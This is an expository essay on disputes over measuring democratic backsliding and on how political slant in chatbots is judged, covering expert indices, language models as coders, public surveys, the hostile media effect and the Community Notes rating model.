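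Most of their indicators concern elections. They reasoned that rulers ban parties, control the media and put loyalists in charge of elections mainly to avoid losing. If more rulers were getting away with this, ruling parties should be losing less often. But in the data, which end around 2020, ruling parties lost more and more often until about 2000, with no clear trend after that. If anything, winners have taken smaller shares of votes and seats.

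The evidence from outside elections is less complete. From 2000 to 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The number of journalists jailed for their work has risen since about 2000, while the number murdered for it has fallen since about 2008.

To get an overall trend, Little and Meng built an index by rescaling twelve indicators to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them. The indicators are the share of adults who can vote, the winner's share of the presidential vote and of legislative seats, the ruling party's years in office, whether it lost the last election, four ratings of how competitive and orderly elections are, and whether the constitution has term limits, succession rules and a procedure for removing the leader. The index and the average V-Dem and Freedom House scores all rose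 steeply at the end of the Cold War. After 2000, the two expert-based averages fell modestly, while the index kept rising slowly and was close to its peak in 2020. If countries are weighted by population, the index drops from about 2018, but the drop mostly disappears without India and China.

India's 2024 election would have had opposing effects on the index, because the BJP stayed in power but won fewer seats. V-Dem recorded a large drop in the US Congress's ability to restrain the president in 2025. The index would hardly register that drop, because it counts election results and written rules, which had not changed.

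### Harsher experts or subtler rulers

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap, and both could be true. One is that the experts changed. In their model of coders, a shared influence such as heavier news coverage affects every expert alike, so that:

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

In one dataset, news reports of attacks on democracy increased from 2000 to a peak in 2019. An expert who reads about more abuses may conclude that rulers are committing more of them, even if reporters have only become better at finding them. She may also start to treat the same behavior as more serious.

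The other explanation is that rulers have switched to methods that the objective indicators miss. Someone who would once have stuffed ballot boxes may now pressure judges and newspaper owners. Little and Meng accept that this is plausible but think it doesn't explain why rulers aren't winning more elections by larger margins, as they should be if they had become better at quiet manipulation.

That challenge is fair but not decisive. A ruler may weaken the courts to avoid prosecution or push through a policy, without affecting votes. Manipulation may also save unpopular governments that would otherwise have lost, which would leave the overall rate of defeat unchanged. Little and Meng mention this second possibility but know of no evidence for it.

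### The V-Dem team's tests for pessimism

Knutsen and colleagues, defending V-Dem, accepted that the rating model would probably miss such a shared change, so they looked for side effects that growing pessimism should produce.

If coders had all become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen in nearly every country. From 2012 to 2022, V-Dem's electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not clearly change in more than 100. In the declining countries, ratings of censorship, free expression and the treatment of civil society fell most often, while ratings of vote buying and election management mostly did not fall. Yearly changes have also become, if anything, less similar across countries.

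These results are strong evidence against a uniform shift, but they don't rule out a selective one, in which experts became harsher mainly toward governments that the news already described as threats to democracy, such as those of Hungary, Turkey and India. Heavier coverage would probably affect ratings most on subjects like censorship.

Another test looked at whether experts revised their old ratings, which they can do when they submit new ones. An expert whose standards had risen might lower past ratings that now seemed too generous. Knutsen and colleagues compared V-Dem's 2019 and 2023 releases on 23 questions. On any given question, fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed a past rating, and the changes were not consistently downward. But this test would miss experts who leave their old ratings alone and rate the present more harshly, which seems the likelier result of a pessimistic mood.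 Revisions were also so rare that most experts may never have reopened their old answers.

The team also looked at how experts disagree. An earlier study of V-Dem's corruption ratings had found that supporters of free markets were no more likely than other experts to rate free-market economies as clean. On whether elections are free and fair, one of V-Dem's most subjective questions, experts disagreed more about recent years and about less democratic countries. Comparisons like these cannot reveal a lean that all the experts share.

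Besides testing experts' standards, V-Dem has tried to make them steadier. Since 2020 it has asked new recruits who rate recent years to rate selected earlier years too, going back to 1900. An expert who has just rated India under the emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government jailed opponents and censored newspapers, may judge the present with more perspective. But experts with this longer view can still lean the same way.

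### How much judgment the facts contain

Knutsen and colleagues also questioned whether factual measures are free of judgment. Researchers who record a party's share of seats must decide how to count independents and which source to trust when two conflict. In the election dataset behind three of Little and Meng's indicators, pairs of coders agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time on one question.

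An indicator that everyone codes identically can also be useless. Their example is a rule that a country is democratic if its name contains the word "democratic", which would count North Korea as a democracy. They found milder versions of the same problem in the index. China scored a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because the index used only four indicators for China and all four are easy to satisfy. Turkey received its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup.

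Little and Meng had warned against using the index to compare countries. They built it to follow the world average over time, and a constant error does not distort that trend. The dispute is therefore about which errors have grown. Little and Meng suspect that experts have become harsher, while Knutsen and colleagues suspect that election facts have become a worse guide to democracy because rulers have learned to avoid abuses that observers can easily document. Neither side has an independent measure that could settle the dispute.

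Coders who disagree about a fact, such as how many seats a party has, can still look up the official count, but no document can settle a judgment, such as whether an election was "fundamentally flawed". Little and Meng's rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, pointed out that V-Dem's own codebook separates factual questions, which staff answer, from questions that need experts.

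### Experts compared with colleagues and the public

Bright Line Watch is a group of American political scientists who have monitored threats to US democracy since 2017. The group regularly asks political scientists at American universities, and a sample of the public, to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. Its members admit that, if attention to backsliding makes experts pessimistic, their own work may contribute to that pessimism. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues used the group's surveys to check whether the most engaged experts were also the most pessimistic.

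Experts who answered many surveys gave much the same ratings as experts who answered only one. In October 2022, experts who tweeted about American democracy at least once a week rated it at 66 on average, compared with 68 for those who used Twitter but rarely discussed the subject and 65 for those who stayed off Twitter. In the summer of 2023, experts whom V-Dem had invited to code gave 12 of 13 countries higher average ratings than other experts did. Experts rated US democracy about ten points higher than the public did.

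These comparisons suggest that V-Dem does not recruit unusually pessimistic people. However, only 44 of the 544 experts in that comparison had coded for V-Dem, and too few of them rated their own specialist country to compare. And if political scientists in general had become too pessimistic, V-Dem's coders would still look normal beside their colleagues. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their surveys began after the bias might have started. The public is not a neutral baseline either, since voters may be pessimistic for other reasons.

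The surveys found that experts agree much more with Democratic voters than with Republican voters. The experts' ratings of 30 democratic principles, from free speech to fair district boundaries, correlated at about 0.8 with Democrats' ratings throughout. Their correlation with Republicans' ratings was moderate at first, dropped sharply starting in the fall of 2019 and again after the 2020 election, and partly recovered in late 2022.

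Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that the experts lean Democratic or that Democrats judged these matters more accurately. Each explanation may hold for some of the questions. After 2020, Republicans became much more worried about election fraud, and the courts and recounts support the experts on that question. In the same period, just as a Republican president was leaving office, experts became less worried that officials were using investigations against political opponents, and a recount can't settle whether they were right. The result is about American academics, so it is weak evidence about how V-Dem's experts on India see the BJP.

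### Predicting expert scores from facts

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to estimate what scores the indices would have given if their standards had not changed. They collected 26 observable facts about each country, such as vote shares, suffrage and changes of government. They then trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. The model learned how these facts related to each index's scores before 2000, when few people were discussing backsliding, and then predicted scores for later years from the facts alone. These are the averages for 167 countries, on a scale from 0 to 1:

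| | 2005 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's electoral index | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| Predicted from facts | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Predicted from facts | 0.607 | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

V-Dem's actual and predicted averages are almost identical until 2012 and then separate, but the gap never reaches 0.05. Freedom House's gap is more than twice as large by 2022. It widens from about 2006, when the organization reworded several questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. Its standards may therefore have changed for administrative reasons, without any shared mood among its analysts.

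Weitzel and colleagues conclude that backsliding is real but began later and was milder than some of the indices suggest. Even this may overstate the decline, because the predicted V-Dem average fell by only 0.011 from 2017 to 2022, which is within the margin of error, and it was still higher in 2022 than in 2012.

India is one of ten countries, along with Hungary and Turkey, where V-Dem's score has developed clearly worse since 2000 than the model predicted from the facts. Experts who had become selectively harsher would produce this pattern, but so would a government that pressured the press and left the vote count alone. The method can detect that the relationship between facts and ratings has changed since 2000, but not whether the raters or the governments changed. It also can't detect a lean that experts already had before 2000, because the model would learn to reproduce it.

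### What the replies left open

In their rejoinder, Little and Meng noted that nobody had disputed their main finding, that electoral competition had not declined. They also said that none of the tests directly checked for the bias they had proposed, as the testers acknowledged. They compared the problem to a hidden cause in a statistical study, where a researcher can rule out many possible causes and still miss the real one.

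They are right about this, but the same could be said after any number of tests, so it isn't evidence that the bias exists. The replies make it unlikely that there was a uniform shift or that V-Dem attracts unusually gloomy recruits. None of these tests would detect a lean that most specialists share and apply to particular governments.

The flat trend in the election facts can hide large declines in a few countries. Little and Meng calculate that if ten of the world's roughly 200 countries each fell by a fifth of the scale, the world average would fall by only a hundredth of it. A steady world average is therefore almost no evidence about India. Little and Meng don't claim that it is, and they believe that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have become less democratic.

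### Coherence objectivity

The philosopher Sharon Crasnow (2025) thinks the dispute calls for a different idea of objectivity. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, she distinguishes three meanings of the word. A coder is objective if she keeps her feelings and interests out of her judgment. A method is objective if it reliably produces knowledge. An account of the world is objective if it gets its subject right. Little and Meng start from doubts about the coders, and V-Dem tries to limit coders' biases through its methods, but Crasnow thinks the main question is whether the measure gets democracy right. Since people dispute what democracy is, nobody can simply compare the measure with the real thing. She therefore proposes "coherence objectivity", under which a measure is objective when its use coheres with scientific practice.

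Crasnow draws on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of temperature measurement. Scientists began with the sensation of heat, which varies from person to person, and used it to make an imperfect measure. They then used what they learned to improve that measure. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, and Crasnow suggests that measures of democracy can develop in the same way. V-Dem's practice of replacing vignettes that experts rank inconsistently would fit this description.

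This is a sensible account of how to improve a measure when nobody can check it against the truth, but a less convincing answer to the worry about bias. If the people who design an index, rate countries for it and use its scores all share a lean, their work may cohere very well and still be biased. Thermometers improved partly because instruments filled with different fluids gave different readings, and scientists had to explain why. Coherence protects against bias only if scientific practice includes checks that can contradict the experts, such as election results or raters with different politics. Little and Meng's indicators are one such check, whatever the faults of their index.

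### Language models as coders

A language model could be another check if its errors differed from the experts'. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Nils Weidmann, Mats Faulborn and David García had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answer V-Dem's questions about 171 countries in 2023. They used V-Dem's wording and gave the models no examples. V-Dem published its ratings for that year after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorized them.

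Both models found roughly the same strengths and weaknesses in each country as the experts did. Across a country's 54 indicators, the average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. But GPT-4o scored about 80% of countries lower than the experts did, and its ratings were 0.28 points lower on average, on scales that mostly run from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 4. Llama scored 97% of countries higher, by an average of 0.5 points. Weidmann and colleagues call these gaps differences rather than errors, because nobody knows the true values.

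The gaps were close to zero for countries on which V-Dem's experts agreed, such as Denmark and Switzerland, and larger for those on which they disagreed, such as Rwanda and Libya. The models were therefore least reliable as substitutes in the cases where researchers would most want another opinion.

When the researchers averaged the two models' ratings, the difference from the experts shrank to about 0.1, even for the difficult countries. The two models' differences partly cancelled, since the average of −0.28 and 0.50 is 0.11. That happened because one model rated lower than the experts and the other higher, which may be luck. If both had been 0.28 too low, their average would have been too. Weidmann and colleagues recommend measuring each model's lean before combining them. That requires trustworthy human ratings for comparison, and a researcher who already has those has less need for the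 models.

### Newer models

In October 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, reported a repeat of the exercise with three newer models. These were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and JEV, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. They used 53 of the indicators and rescored the older models' answers for comparison:

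| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem | Average difference from V-Dem | Exact matches | Exact matches where V-Dem's rating had changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |

All three newer models rate countries lower than the experts do, so averaging their ratings would not cancel the difference. The average would be 0.14 below the experts' ratings, which is further off than GPT-6 Luna alone. If Weidmann and colleagues had started with these three models, they would have had no reason to think that averaging helps.

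The experts' ratings may be too generous and the models' ratings right. But if Little and Meng are correct that heavier news coverage has made experts too pessimistic, training on the same coverage may have made the models' ratings even more pessimistic.

Denney and DiGiuseppe also warn that the newer models may have memorized V-Dem's ratings, which were public before their training, so a match with the experts could be recall rather than independent judgment. All five models did worse on the 877 ratings that had changed since 2022. This doesn't prove memorization, because ratings that change may simply be harder to judge. GPT-4o showed the same weakness, and it can't have seen the 2023 ratings. But it could have learned V-Dem's earlier ratings, which would be wrong where something had changed. Either way, the models are weakest at recognizing change, and the word "still" makes the question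 about India a question about change.

GPT-6 Luna's confidence did not indicate this. The model assigned an average probability of 91% to the answers it chose but matched the experts only 52% of the time. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its actual rate of agreement with the experts.

Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness when models rated the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries, decade by decade. For France, the civil society ratings correlated at 0.87 with V-Dem's index, but changes from one decade to the next correlated at only 0.40. Songhori also averaged four models, on the assumption that independent models rarely share the same error. Denney and DiGiuseppe's results give reason to doubt that assumption, since models from three companies all fell on the same side of the experts.

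### One language model grading another

A tester who uses one language model to grade another's political answers has the same problem. The agreement that companies report between graders would look just as good if all of them shared a lean. Adding graders reduces random error, but it reduces a lean only if some of the graders lean the other way. (A model that is pessimistic about foreign governments is not necessarily left-wing or right-wing, so the coding studies don't show which way political graders lean.)

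Suppose a tester asks a model for the best case that Indian democracy is healthy and receives a fluent essay about high turnout. A BJP supporter might object that it leaves out the strongest argument, which is that voters took away the party's majority in 2024 while its critics were calling the country an autocracy. Graders that learned from much the same text as the model might all miss the omission. A shared lean can also make scores too harsh. If a grader overrates essays critical of the BJP, it will report an imbalance between two equally good essays. A tester therefore can't correct for a shared lean by assuming that it always raises the model's scores.

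Memorized judgments can also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If a chatbot calls India an "electoral autocracy" and a grader marks this as accurate, both may be repeating V-Dem's classification. Their agreement would then add no evidence beyond the judgment of V-Dem's experts.

Comparisons over time need particular care because testers often replace their graders when better models come out. Little and Meng's equation then applies to chatbots, with the change in a score equal to the real change in the chatbot plus any change in the grader. A tester can separate the two by keeping the old answers and having the new grader mark them again. If the new grader gives them lower scores, it is stricter than the old one, but the tester still won't know which grader was right. Finding that out requires a judgment from outside the models, and the tester has to choose who makes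 it.

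## Whose judgment of political slant should count?

Testers can ask experts, a sample of the public, members of each political side, or another language model to judge a chatbot's slant. The best choice depends on the test's aim. Experts are usually the best judges of whether a reply is accurate, but only people on each side can say whether they think it treats them fairly. A language model is useful mainly as a cheap substitute for human judges, and only if its ratings match theirs.

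### Four possible judges

Experts can notice errors and omissions that many voters would miss. A specialist in Indian politics, for example, would spot a wrong seat count, or an essay on press freedom that ignores tax raids on news organizations. But an expert can know the facts without knowing where the political middle is. American political scientists agreed much more with Democratic voters than with Republican ones in the Bright Line Watch surveys, so Republicans have little reason to accept those experts' idea of balance. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favor one side.

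A sample of the public has a better claim to represent chatbot users. Ordinary people can also judge accuracy fairly well. Wojcik and colleagues cite a study in which small, politically balanced groups' ratings of news headlines predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. But the average judgment depends on which public the tester samples. On the India question, an Indian sample would include many BJP voters, while an American one would consist mostly of people with no firm opinion, and neither average is obviously the right midpoint.

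Members of each side are best placed to notice when a model's reply omits their strongest argument. But they also have a reason to complain about fair treatment, since complaints may win them better treatment next time. Someone must also decide which sides to include. A panel of BJP supporters and opponents would leave out Indians who care more about caste, region or religion than about the party.

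A language model is the cheapest judge, but its judgments may not match people's. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models judging news articles often labeled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles and only 2.0% of far-right ones. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, adds in *AI's Political Architecture* that the public is unlikely to trust companies that use their own models to grade their own products. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.)

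### How Americans judge chatbots

Hall had already asked the public in 2025, when he and the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had 10,007 Americans judge answers from 24 language models made by eight companies. The study's 30 questions covered topics such as the death penalty, school vouchers, tariffs and whether Russia is an ally. The Washington Post later took its questions from this study.

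Raters saw two answers at a time without the models' names, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They reported whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then gave the direction of any bias, Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers collected 180,126 judgments, or 18 per person.

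*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller one in the models of seven. Some of these slants must have been slight, because Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times Google's, and xAI's had the second largest, although Elon Musk had promised a neutral product.

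The researchers calculated an average slant for each model, where negative numbers mean a lean toward the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and raters saw it as leaning Democratic on 27 topics and neutral on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and raters saw it as leaning Democratic on six topics and Republican on three, with no clear lean on the other 21. If each judgment counts as −1, 0 or 1, o3's score means that the share of "left" judgments was 17 percentage points higher than the share of "right" judgments. That is a clear lean, but many raters must have seen no slant or the opposite one.

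The answers about the death penalty show what raters were reacting to. Raters called an Alibaba model's answer left-leaning. It argued for abolition because executed people get no second chance, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Raters called an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning. Gemini's answer gave strong arguments on both sides, and they called it neutral.

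Hall's team repeated the exercise in late summer 2025 with newer models and got a different order. Grok was now the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models compared, and Republicans again saw more of it than Democrats did in every model. The direction of the main finding was the same as before, although the ranking of companies had changed within a few months.

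The researchers also tested a simple fix, which was to instruct models to take a neutral stance. The resulting answers used words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful" more often. Raters considered these answers better and less slanted. The drop in perceived slant was larger among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. In the later survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that raters had judged unslanted, although each party liked answers slanted its own way more than the other party did.

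This is good evidence that people don't just want a chatbot to agree with them. It is weaker evidence that the instruction made the answers fairer, because cautious wording can make an answer look balanced without adding anything to it. A chatbot could call Indian democracy "complex" and still present only one side's evidence.

### Is the slant in the answer or in the rater?

A rater may see slant because of their own politics, or because the model made a true statement they dislike, for example that courts rejected the lawsuits over the 2020 election. A company that changed its model in response to such a rating would make the model less accurate.

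Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that most of their questions are about competing values, which facts can't settle, and that Democrats and independents saw the slant too. The agreement across parties is the stronger point, because if raters were only objecting to answers they disliked, Democrats should have seen a lean to the right or no lean at all. Raters also didn't know which company made each model, so they can't have been judging its reputation.

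Neither point rules out a mistake that both parties share. If most people treat current law as the neutral position, an answer that recommends changing the law will seem slanted however good its arguments are. Some of the questions, such as those on tariffs and gun control, have factual parts. Hall accepts that a wrong answer can look neutral and a right one slanted. He told Harrison that the team planned to test questions on which the facts are clear, and that a chatbot might seem biased just for taking the tone of "I'll just tell you facts". At a Hoover Institution event, Westwood called neutrality "a moving target" because perceptions vary with the user's ideology and the topic.

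Research on news coverage shows how strong a rater's own politics can be. In 1985 the psychologists Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, described an experiment with 144 Stanford students. All of them watched the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, which raised the question of Israel's responsibility. The group included 68 students who called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 who called themselves pro-Arab and 49 with mixed or neutral views. These were their average answers:

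| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers whom the coverage would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the coverage favored the other, a pattern now known as the hostile media effect. Averaging their ratings hides this disagreement. Weighting the two sides equally gives 4.8, which would suggest that almost everyone considered the coverage fair. Pooling the partisan students gives 4.0, because more of them were pro-Israeli.

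Vallone and colleagues found two causes. The sides had different standards, so coverage that gave both cases equal weight would seem unfair to anyone who thought one case was much stronger. They also disagreed about what they had watched, giving different estimates of favorable and unfavorable references. When the researchers adjusted for this disagreement, the sides still differed on fairness. A statistical model can adjust for raters' different thresholds, but this is harder when raters perceive the content of the same reply differently.

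Students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their side. This makes it harder to settle disputes about slant by recruiting knowledgeable partisans, though those students were also more emotionally involved, and the study couldn't fully separate knowledge from involvement. Neutral students weren't reliable judges either. Their average was closer to the pro-Israeli view, but only the less informed among them shared it, and the better informed fell about midway between the sides. Vallone and colleagues warned that Americans who call themselves neutral might lean toward Israel without realizing it.

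The effect doesn't always appear. Before the Beirut study, the same researchers showed articles about the 1980 presidential election to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was already over. Weak feelings may also help explain why so many Democrats in the 2025 study saw a lean toward their own side. Committed supporters and critics of the BJP, asked about Indian democracy, would probably respond more like the students who watched the Beirut coverage.

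Ordinary raters can agree across party lines when the question is narrow. For *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) recruited 749 people online to rate 10,502 political articles from 13 major American news outlets and two political blogs. Raters had to pass a test of political knowledge and could rate at most 100 articles each. They answered separate questions about whether an article was positive, neutral or negative toward Democrats and toward Republicans. Two people rated each article, and only one of them saw the name of the outlet.

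The ratings did not correlate with the raters' own party. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the New York Times averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11. The blogs Daily Kos and Breitbart were further apart, at −0.24 and 0.17. Opinion articles on Fox News averaged 0.28, and its descriptive news averaged 0.03. Most outlets were mildly negative toward both parties and differed mainly in which party they criticized more.

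Budak and colleagues got this agreement partly by asking about something easier to judge than fairness. A tester could similarly ask whether a reply makes the BJP look good or bad. A supporter and a critic might give the same answer even if they disagree about whether the BJP deserves it. But an article that assumes one side's view of abortion without mentioning either party could score zero on this scale. Narrow questions also don't guarantee agreement, since the students who watched the Beirut coverage disagreed about the share of favorable references.

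### Reporting each group separately

When raters disagree, a tester can publish each group's score instead of one average. Barbara Plank, Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard argued in 2014 that disagreement between annotators of language data reveals debatable cases, so researchers should keep it rather than remove it. Budak and colleagues cite this argument to explain why raters disagreed about which articles were political. A story about President Obama's vacation plans, for example, could be politics or lifestyle news.

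For the Beirut coverage, separate reporting would give 2.9 and 6.7 instead of a combined average of 4.8. Separate reporting also makes agreement more informative. The best reply to the charge that Americans only reported their own politics in the 2025 study is that Democrats saw a left-leaning slant too, which a combined average would have hidden.

The method needs enough raters in each group for a stable average, and the tester has to choose the groups, preferably before seeing the results. Members of the same group can also disagree. BJP supporters who like the party for its economic policy may judge a reply about minorities differently from those who like it for its Hindu nationalism.

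Separate scores also don't produce a single ranking or a passing grade. A buyer could require every group to rate a chatbot as roughly balanced, but then any group could fail it by calling every reply unfair. Comparing its scores with other chatbots' would be harder to abuse in this way. If BJP supporters give every chatbot a low score, a buyer learns little from their score for one of them, but would learn something if they scored it much lower than its rivals.

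### The formula behind Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, uses a method that allows for both political disagreement and harsh raters, and it doesn't need to know anyone's party. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate these notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system, first called Birdwatch and now Community Notes, originally required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", which left it open to coordinated groups. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced this rule with a model that predicts each rating as a sum:

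predicted rating = overall mean + rater effect + item effect + (rater's viewpoint × item's viewpoint)

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater effect measures how generously a person rates notes overall. The item effect measures how helpful people find a note after adjusting for their generosity and viewpoints. The product of the rater's and note's viewpoint scores is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model learns these viewpoints from the ratings alone, by placing people close together when they rate the same notes similarly.

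Unlike V-Dem's rating model, this one lets two camps rank the same items in opposite orders without treating either camp as noise.

Suppose ten Indian voters rate three chatbot replies to the question "Is India still a democracy?" Eight of the voters are critics of the BJP and two are supporters. Based on earlier ratings, the model has placed the critics at 1 and the supporters at −1. The overall mean is 0.5, and all the rater effects are 0.

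| Reply | Each critic's rating | Each supporter's rating | Plain average | Item effect | Item viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies several definitions in turn | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Calls India an autocracy | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Calls India a healthy democracy | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the reply that calls India an autocracy, the model predicts a critic's rating as 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1, and a supporter's as 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0. Both predictions match the real ratings, so viewpoints fully explain the ratings and the item effect stays at zero. The plain average is high only because critics outnumber supporters. The reply that applies several definitions gets a high item effect because viewpoints can't explain why both sides liked it.

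In practice, the model also penalizes large values to keep a few ratings from having too much influence. With the penalties used in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), which come from X's published code, the item effect of the reply that both sides liked drops only from 0.5 to 0.49, and the other item effects stay at almost exactly zero.

The ratings can't show where zero on the viewpoint scale belongs. If the model placed the critics at 0.4 and the supporters at −1.6, the "autocracy" reply could have an item effect of 0.3 and the "healthy democracy" reply −0.3, and every prediction would be the same. The penalties determine where zero goes. Because they discourage extreme viewpoints, they tend to put it closer to the larger camp, though a heavier penalty on item effects limits this. A panel made up mostly of critics could therefore give a small advantage to replies that critics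 like. A tester can mostly avoid this by recruiting equal numbers from each side and giving everyone the same number of replies to rate. X can't control who takes part. A small minority of its users cast most of the ratings, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that these users affect which notes become visible.

People may also disagree along more than one line. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this on a July 2026 release of 55.7 million ratings. Giving each rater and note a second viewpoint reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third barely reduced it further. They interpret the first viewpoint as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The label for the second is uncertain, but the viewpoint is probably more than a quirk of particular topics, because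 a version the model learned from other topics also helped predict how people rated notes on COVID and Ukraine.

The second line of disagreement also matters for whether X publishes a note. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that caused little disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Replies about India could divide people in a similar way. Two opponents of the BJP might agree about Modi but disagree about whether to trust a Swedish institute's ratings of their country, and a model that assigns each person one viewpoint could not record that disagreement separately.

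### Agreement and accuracy

The item effect is higher for replies that both sides accept, but these may be bland or false. Meta has adopted the same principle. Under the rules in its *Community Notes*, a new note appears only after people who disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful.

Accurate notes often fail this test. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation did not get enough agreement for publication. The group decided which notes were accurate, and many Republicans might dispute its choices. But data from X show a similar pattern by topic. Andreou and Sirivianos report that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% about elections and 6.7% about immigration. Some of the unpublished notes were presumably bad, but *Consensus Stability of Community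 Notes on X* (2026) also concludes that many accurate notes on politically sensitive subjects remain unpublished.

A false statement can pass if both sides believe it. Polls have long found that Americans greatly overestimate how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. If that mistake is common in both parties, a reply that repeats it could get a high item effect. There is less evidence of this problem than of missing notes. *Community Notes* reports early research suggesting that, at least on some subjects, notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate.

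Bland replies are a greater risk for chatbots, since people in the 2025 study liked cautious wording. X reduces the risk by asking whether a note is helpful rather than whether it is fair, because a note that says nothing isn't helpful. Requiring agreement between the sides would also catch some absurd answers. In February 2024, Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and most Democrats and Republicans would presumably have rated that answer poorly. The method works less well when one side prefers a vague answer. If a chatbot says that people disagree about who won the 2020 election, voters who doubt the result may find that more helpful than a correct answer, while other voters may still rate it as partly helpful.

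A tester shouldn't fail a reply only because it has a low item effect, since a chatbot usually has to answer, whereas X can leave a post without a note. The tester can use the item's viewpoint to see which side objected, then check what that side objected to. If BJP supporters reject an accurate seat count, the chatbot should keep it. But no record can prove them wrong if they reject the assumption that a democracy must have a free press, so the chatbot should present that requirement as part of one definition among several.

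## Does the choice of opposites and midpoint favor one side?

The result of a paired test depends on whether the two things it compares are opposites, and a position on a left–right scale depends on where the tester puts the middle. The choice of pair or midpoint can make the same answers look fair or slanted.

### How testers choose opposites

The simplest pair is a claim and its logical opposite, such as "India is a democracy" and "India is not a democracy". But people on the left and right also admire different presidents and trust different newspapers, so some testers pair things that play similar roles on each side.

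*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* introduced a dataset of this kind, Polarized Contrastive Pairs, in May 2026. Its 50 pairs include socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. A tester asks the model how good, bad, right or wrong each side of a pair is, using five wordings that range from a plain "tell me" to a request for an argument. This makes 1,000 pairs of requests per model.

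Obama and Reagan match fairly well, since both served two terms and their parties still admire them, but their records differ. An answer about Reagan's faults would probably mention the secret arms sales to Iran, and one about Obama's might mention drone strikes. A grader who finds one answer harsher has to decide whether the difference comes from the presidents' records or from the model.

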